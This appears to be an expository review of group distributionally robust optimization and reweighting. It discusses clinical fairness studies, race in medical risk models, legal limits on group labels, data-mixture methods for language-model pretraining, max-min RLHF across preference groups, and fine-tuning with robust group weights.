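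The other study, *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026), used 889 chest scans, grouped by each combination of sex and four diagnoses. Only five training scans came from women with squamous cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer. The researchers added a penalty to group DRO to keep its weights from concentrating on one group, and tried five penalty strengths. For these women, the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of cases found, was 0.46 with a loss that emphasises hard examples and 0.64 with group DRO at the best penalty strength.

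That result is fragile. The scores for the five penalty strengths, from weakest to strongest, were 0.53, 0.33, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.32, and Johnny and colleagues compared them on the same 155 scans they used for the final result. In their equations, the penalty also doesn't affect the weight updates or the model's gradient. If their code follows the equations, the differences between strengths are run-to-run noise.

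### Why the image benchmarks gave a different answer

On Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by tens of points, while on tabular data it rarely raised it by even one. One reason is how the groups are defined. Each Waterbirds group combines a label with a background, so a classifier that relies on the background fails on every waterbird on land. A tabular group such as "women" contains both labels, and a rule that works for most people usually works for many women too, so no shortcut fails on the whole group.

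The second reason is that models can identify the groups more easily in tables than in images. A decision tree can split on a column for sex, or on columns correlated with it, whereas a network must learn to recognise both the bird and the background from pixels, with only 56 examples of waterbirds on land. Singh and colleagues add that overfitting may be less severe in data with few input features, so results on the training set are more likely to hold for new cases.

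When groups are defined by a trait alone, a group's overall accuracy can also hide a failure on one label, as with the blond men in CelebA. In the hospital data, a model that predicted survival for every patient aged 75 to 90 would be 96% accurate in that group and miss every death.

### Adding a group label to clinical models

In theory, adding the group label to a flexible model with enough data cannot harm any group. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested how often it does harm in practice. In one example, they trained logistic regressions with and without age and sex to screen 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea. Including age and sex cut the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but two of the six groups did worse.

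| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

Like the linear classifier in their example with 101 people, this model had no terms for combinations of age and sex. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained the same kind of model on six clinical datasets. On four of them, at least one group had a significantly higher test error with the group labels than without them.

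No remedy worked on every dataset. Giving each combination of traits its own term removed the harm to older men in one dataset of heart patients but harmed older women. Separate models for each group removed all the harm in another dataset. On a dataset that included HIV status as a trait, separate models raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30. Suriyakumar and colleagues had rebalanced the labels within groups beforehand, so the error rates do not apply directly to a clinic.

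Suriyakumar and colleagues also examined race, in a model predicting death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race to a logistic regression lowered the overall test error by 1.4 points and the error for white men by 8.1 points. It raised the error for Black men by 2.7 points and for men of other races by 1.9 points. Men in the last group would have had a test error 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race. The test set had only about 400 patients in six groups, so the size of each effect is uncertain. They recommend including race only where there is evidence that it helps, while still recording it to check how well the model works for each group.

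### Taking race out of a depression model

*Preparing for the bedside* describes a US hospital system that faced this choice with a model for postpartum depression. The model, a logistic regression with 32 inputs including race, was meant to prompt low-risk help such as patient education and social-work referrals. The system's reviewers noted that race does not directly cause the illness. They also doubted that clinicians could interpret race, or act on it, if the software listed it among the main reasons for a prediction.

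The team tested several replacements on the hospital's 8,007 births in 2019. Doctors had recorded depression in about 14% of White patients and 7% of the others. The table gives results at a risk threshold of 0.3. The last four columns are calculated from the gaps, ratios and overall rates in the study.

| Model | Precision | White patients flagged | Other patients flagged | White cases missed | Other cases missed |
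| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, with race | 48% | 29% | 12% | 3% | 9% |
| Race inputs set to zero | 54% | 22% | 14% | 4% | 5% |
| Retrained without race | 70% | 18% | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Retrained without race, reweighted | 70% | 14% | 7% | 26% | 31% |

Setting the race inputs to zero flagged more non-White patients and missed fewer of their cases. Retraining the model without race narrowed the gap in flagged patients by a similar amount, but it flagged fewer people in both groups, mostly by removing false alarms. The health system preferred the retrained model. The study did not report a model retrained with race, so the better precision may come from the retraining rather than from leaving race out.

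The reweighted model, which used Kamiran and Calders' weights, missed far more cases in both groups. The weights alone probably don't explain this, since they should raise the predicted risk for the group with the lower recorded prevalence. The ROC-AUC was still 0.97, so the model ranked patients as well as before, and a lower threshold would probably have caught most of the missed cases.

The team also tested the models on 37,673 births from a wider research network, where White and non-White patients had nearly the same recorded prevalence. The original model flagged both groups at similar rates. A version reweighted with the first hospital's recorded prevalences flagged non-White patients 1.35 times as often as White patients, which shows that weights that compensate for one hospital's records can create a gap at another.

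### The same weights with opposite effects

Two other postpartum-depression studies used the same weights, with opposite results for minority patients. In 2021, Park and colleagues studied people enrolled in Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes. According to the review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, the model without weights found true cases 19 percentage points less often in the disadvantaged group. With reweighting, it found them 2 points more often in that group. The ratio of the groups' rates of positive predictions rose from 0.31 to 0.79. Another review, *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, reports that reweighting reduced the bias between Black and White patients more than leaving out race did.

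Wong and colleagues started from the opposite situation. Their models predicted the results of a questionnaire that the hospital gives patients after they give birth, because diagnoses and prescriptions can understate depression among minority women. The odds of screening positive were about 1.4 times as high for minority patients as for non-Hispanic White patients.

Without weights, the share of cases the models missed was 18.4 percentage points lower among minority patients than among White patients. With weights, it was 1.8 points higher. Wong and colleagues report only the gap, not each group's rate, so the 20-point change could come from missing more minority patients, missing fewer White patients, or both. They warn that the weights may bring back the bias that their choice of label had avoided.

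Both results follow from the formula that explained the simulations, in which the weights move each group's predicted risk towards the overall prevalence. The depression labels in the Medicaid data came from recorded care, where minority patients appeared less often, while those in Wong and colleagues' data came from screening, where minority patients appeared more often. The group that the weights helped therefore depended on how depression was labelled.

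### Legal limits on group labels

The law often determines whether a classifier may use the group. In US lending, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to consider race or sex when they evaluate an applicant's creditworthiness. Statistically sound scoring systems may use age if they do not count old age against an applicant. The regulation also generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex, except for home loans, where they must collect this information for monitoring, and for tests of their own compliance.

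The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The article covers bias correction during development and does not authorise a lender to use ethnicity as an input when it scores an applicant.

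## Group weights in the training of language models

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text from many sources. When the groups are sources such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers, each source's group weight is its share of the training text. Developers of early models set these shares by judgement. Some researchers now set them with group DRO, and others apply the min-max idea to groups of people who want different answers from the same model.

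The source of a passage is usually clear from its text, since computer code looks nothing like a court ruling. In theory, a flexible enough model with unlimited data could therefore do as well as possible on every source, whatever the weights. Real models have limited capacity and typically see each text once, so the weights affect what they learn.

### Choosing a mixture with a small model

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, worked mainly with The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Their method has three steps:

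1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture.
2. Train another model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO over the sources. A source's group weight rises with the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text.
3. Average the group weights over the proxy's training, discard the proxy, and train a large model in the ordinary way on text sampled in those proportions.

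In the second step, every source is equally likely to supply each training example, and the group weights scale the gradients. The weight update requires non-negative losses, so the method sets each token's difference to zero if it is negative. It also gives every source a tiny minimum weight.

Group DRO normally keeps the trained model, but DoReMi keeps only the weights, which estimate the solution to the dual problem. Support for using DoReMi on neural networks comes from experiments, as it does for group DRO.

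### Why excess loss replaces raw loss

Some text is unpredictable for any model. Suppose one source consists of random serial numbers. The reference model has a loss of 5.0 per token on it, and the proxy has 5.1. The losses on web pages are 2.9 and 3.4. If both sources start with equal weights and the step size is 1, as in DoReMi, one update on the raw loss raises the weight of the serial numbers to 85%, and a second raises it to 97%. One update on the excess loss instead gives web pages 60%, because the proxy has more room to improve there.

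Very easy text also has a small excess loss, since both models predict it well. The large gains disappeared when Xie and colleagues used only the proxy's loss, which gives more weight to the hardest sources, or only the negative of the reference model's loss, which gives more weight to the easiest.

Excess loss resembles regret, but the reference model's loss is not the lowest achievable. If a source has a small share of the default mixture, the reference model may predict it poorly, and the excess loss then understates how much the proxy could improve. Xie and colleagues reduce the dependence on the default mixture by repeating the procedure, using each round's weights as the next round's default. On the GLaM dataset, they started from equal weights. A large model trained on the first round's mixture did about as well as one trained on equal weights. The second round's mixture matched the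 performance of weights that other developers had tuned directly on the test tasks.

### What the reweighting gained

On The Pile, the large model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 6.5 points higher on average over five language tasks when trained with DoReMi's weights than with the default weights. With DoReMi's weights, it reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Finding the weights took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model.

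| Source | Default share | DoReMi share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 10.5% | 0.4% |

The loss fell on all 22 sources, including those whose share shrank. The highest loss on any source fell from 1.71 to 1.46. In the three-value example, lowering one group's risk raised the other's, but here training on one source also improves predictions on others. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very unpredictable text needs few examples, while extra text of medium difficulty improves predictions everywhere.

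However, the weights depend on the proxy. With a proxy of 1 billion parameters, the method gave the largest increase in share to OpenWebText instead of Pile-CC, and the large model's highest loss was 1.58. That proxy did worse on every source than a model of the same size trained normally on the default mixture. Xie and colleagues suspect that group DRO works less well for larger models, perhaps because it weights the loss instead of sampling more text.

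### Adaptive weights against simple mixtures

Adaptive weights do less well in later comparisons. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways of choosing a mixture, including three versions of DoReMi. They trained models of 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters at six levels of computation, and measured the loss on correct answers in coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge.

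UniMax, a fixed rule, was the best of the nine both when text was plentiful and when the sources had to repeat. It makes the shares as equal as possible without repeating any source more than a set number of times. For example, an equal split of 100 billion tokens over the paper's 19 sources would give each 5.3 billion. Wikipedia has only 3.7 billion, so under a limit of one pass UniMax uses all of them and gives the rest of its share to larger sources.

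UniMax is designed for mixtures of languages and assumes that every language is equally useful. *GRAPE* (2025) also covers language mixtures, but it applies group DRO to the tasks the developer wants the model to do well, prioritising those that lag behind.

Held and colleagues improved on UniMax by training one small model per source and using its results to estimate how useful that source was. These estimates measure usefulness for a developer's chosen tasks and do not protect the worst source.

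Two smaller comparisons gave different results. In *Aioli* (2024), with 160-million-parameter models, each earlier mixing method did worse than equal sampling on at least one of six datasets, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token). The paper's new method beat equal sampling on all six, but by only 0.27 points on average. In *DataFlex* (2026), DoReMi and a method that changes the mixture during training both beat sampling the sources in their natural proportions on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the scores were about 25 to 26%, and guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%.

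*Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) presents a method that changes the mixture of data sources during training. Unlike DoReMi, it favours the sources with the highest raw loss. On The Pile, its mixture was closer to equal shares than the default, and it trained models more efficiently than fixed mixtures did.

The most informative comparison for DoReMi includes a mixture with only one source. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from 17 sources in The Pile, then averaged their accuracy over 13 benchmarks.

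| Mixture | Average accuracy | Computation to find the mixture (ByDoRe = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights set by people | 45.75% | – |
| Pile-CC only | 47.83% | – |
| DoReMi | 47.94% | 88 |
| RegMix | 48.22% | 128 |
| ByDoRe | 48.50% | 1 |

Training on web pages alone gave 95% of DoReMi's improvement over the weights set by people. Most of that improvement probably comes from using more web text, a change that can be found without min-max training. ByDoRe, Yuan and colleagues' own method, adjusts the mixture to lower the loss on a validation sample of web pages. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a regression that predicts performance from the shares. DoReMi was steadier than RegMix in a harder test limited to GitHub code and Enron emails. It averaged 38.2%, compared with 33.2% for RegMix and 37.7% for the weights set by people.

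Regression on many small runs has since become a popular approach, according to *LinMix* (2026). *LinMix* improves the test mixtures by including each source either at its maximum allowed share or not at all. In models of 1 and 4 billion parameters, this raised scores by up to 46% on a coding benchmark and 14% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with regression on the usual random mixtures. Like ByDoRe, it aims for a good average on chosen targets, not the best result on the worst source.

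### One model for people who disagree

After this first stage of training, developers usually adapt the model to human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict their choices. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the standard formula gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

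e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

The language model then trains to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

A single reward model averages over the preferences of people who disagree. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% with probability 0.2. The average probability is 0.76, so the reward model scores A higher and the language model favours it for everyone. A group-blind classifier similarly follows the larger group's labels when they outweigh the smaller group's.

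In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on how far a single reward model for all groups is from the one that fits group u. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η_u), where η_u is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how much more its preferences differ from the other groups' than theirs differ from each other. When the share falls from 50% to 10%, the bound rises by a factor of 1.8. They call this an impossibility result because more feedback in the same proportions does not remove the gap.

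Their remedy first sorts people into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices and then refitting the models. The language model then trains on the group that currently has the lowest average reward, and this group can change at every step. *MPO* (2025) connects this to the dual problem, which here means training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the best achievable total as small as possible.

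Max-min training still has to compromise between groups if the model's input doesn't identify the user's group. Suppose the majority gets a reward of 1 from answer A and 0 from B, and the minority the reverse. If we ignore the penalty, the max-min model gives each answer half the time, so each group gets an average reward of 0.5. A model whose input includes the group can give A to the majority and B to the minority, so both get a reward of 1.

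Rewards are also hard to compare between groups. The formula depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged but may change which group counts as worst off. Max-min training on rewards therefore needs a common scale, which the pairwise comparisons alone do not provide.

In a small experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. RLHF with one reward model produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted.

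A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 in place of human users. A single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's when the groups were equal in size, but 72% and 42% when the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one. Across three pairs of groups, after training on such unequal data, the model's answers matched the minority's preferences better than the starting model's answers only 45 to 46% of the time. With max-min training, the figure was 56 to 60%.

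That comparison favours max-min training, because its reward models apparently learned from equal numbers of users in each group. Its advantage over a single reward model trained on equal numbers was between 0.8 and 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

### Telling the model which group it serves

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add the group to the prompt, which makes the model group-aware. They also skip the reward model. Their main version trains directly on the comparisons with the loss

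−ln σ(βh)

where h is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same quantity for the rejected answer. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets the scale. The method minimises the largest group's loss with a form of the group DRO update. Since this loss is a prediction error, adding a constant to a group's rewards does not affect it.

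When the prompt includes the group, the model can give different groups different answers to the same question. The min-max objective then mainly has to correct for differences in group size and difficulty. Consistent with this, Ramesh and colleagues find no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups are similar in both. In simulations where groups were the same size but differed in difficulty, inverse-frequency weighting changed nothing, while the min-max objective lowered the worst group's loss.

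They also trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Averaged over five runs, the min-max version had a lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary preference training. It raised the weights of groups 2 and 5, which had started with the lowest accuracy. These groups are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order of the countries. Japan had the most data.

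Ramesh and colleagues always treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred one and a random other answer as rejected, so the training data did not reflect how divided each country was. A two-option question that splits a country 51 to 49 produces the same training pair as one that splits it 99 to 1.

### Group DRO in fine-tuning

Most language models are trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, whereas the theory of group DRO assumes plain gradient steps. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) combine an Adam-like step with a penalty that keeps the group weights from concentrating on one group in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*. They prove convergence for non-convex losses, but their experiments cover areas such as tabular data and unbalanced classes, not language-model training.

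*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the group weights for fine-tuning. Its models read messages between patients and clinicians, label each sentence with one or more of nine communication codes and 38 sub-codes, and mark the supporting words. The nine codes are the groups, and each has between 26 and 930 annotations in a training set of only 1,268 sentences. A small batch may therefore contain no example of a rare code, which makes the measured loss for that code erratic.

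STaR-DRO changes the group DRO update in three ways. It uses a running average of each group's loss, divided by the average loss of the groups in the batch. It replaces the exponential update with one based on powers, which can set a group's weight to exactly zero. Finally, it converts the weights into loss multipliers that are never below 1. For nine groups and a weight of q, the multiplier is

1 + (U − 1) × ((9q − 1)/8)^0.75

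when q is above 1/9, and 1 otherwise. U is the largest multiplier allowed, between 10 and 30 in the experiments. With U = 10, a group with a weight of 0.2 gets a multiplier of 2.6, while a group with a weight of zero still counts once. Easy groups do lose some relative influence, because the method divides the total loss by the sum of the multipliers.

The table gives F1 scores for the codes, with those for the sub-codes in brackets.

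| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 77.9 (63.2) | 75.9 (61.9) | 77.8 (64.5) |
| 3 billion | 78.9 (64.9) | 76.7 (63.6) | 80.0 (66.0) |
| 8 billion | 78.6 (66.5) | 76.9 (64.3) | 79.8 (66.8) |
| 70 billion | 79.2 (67.8) | 80.0 (68.7) | 81.5 (69.3) |

Ordinary group DRO lowered both scores in the three smaller models and raised them in the largest. STaR-DRO raised every score except the smallest model's code score, which fell from 77.86 to 77.78. Fodeh and colleagues nevertheless write that it improved both scores at all four sizes. The gains over ordinary fine-tuning are between 0.3 and 2.2 points. The main comparison has no fixed-weight baseline, so it does not show whether simple inverse-frequency weights would have done as well.

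Fodeh and colleagues measure robustness by each group's validation loss, not its F1 score. On average, STaR-DRO lowered this loss by 21.3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning and by 14.8% compared with group DRO. A lower loss did not guarantee better labels. Group DRO lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average group loss from 0.328 to 0.301, but the model's F1 scores fell.

For that model, STaR-DRO and group DRO had almost the same loss on the rare codes, about 0.286. STaR-DRO's advantage came from the frequent codes, where its loss was 0.309 and group DRO's was 0.332. Raising the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered STaR-DRO's loss on all nine codes, which agrees with the earlier finding that group weights need strong regularisation.
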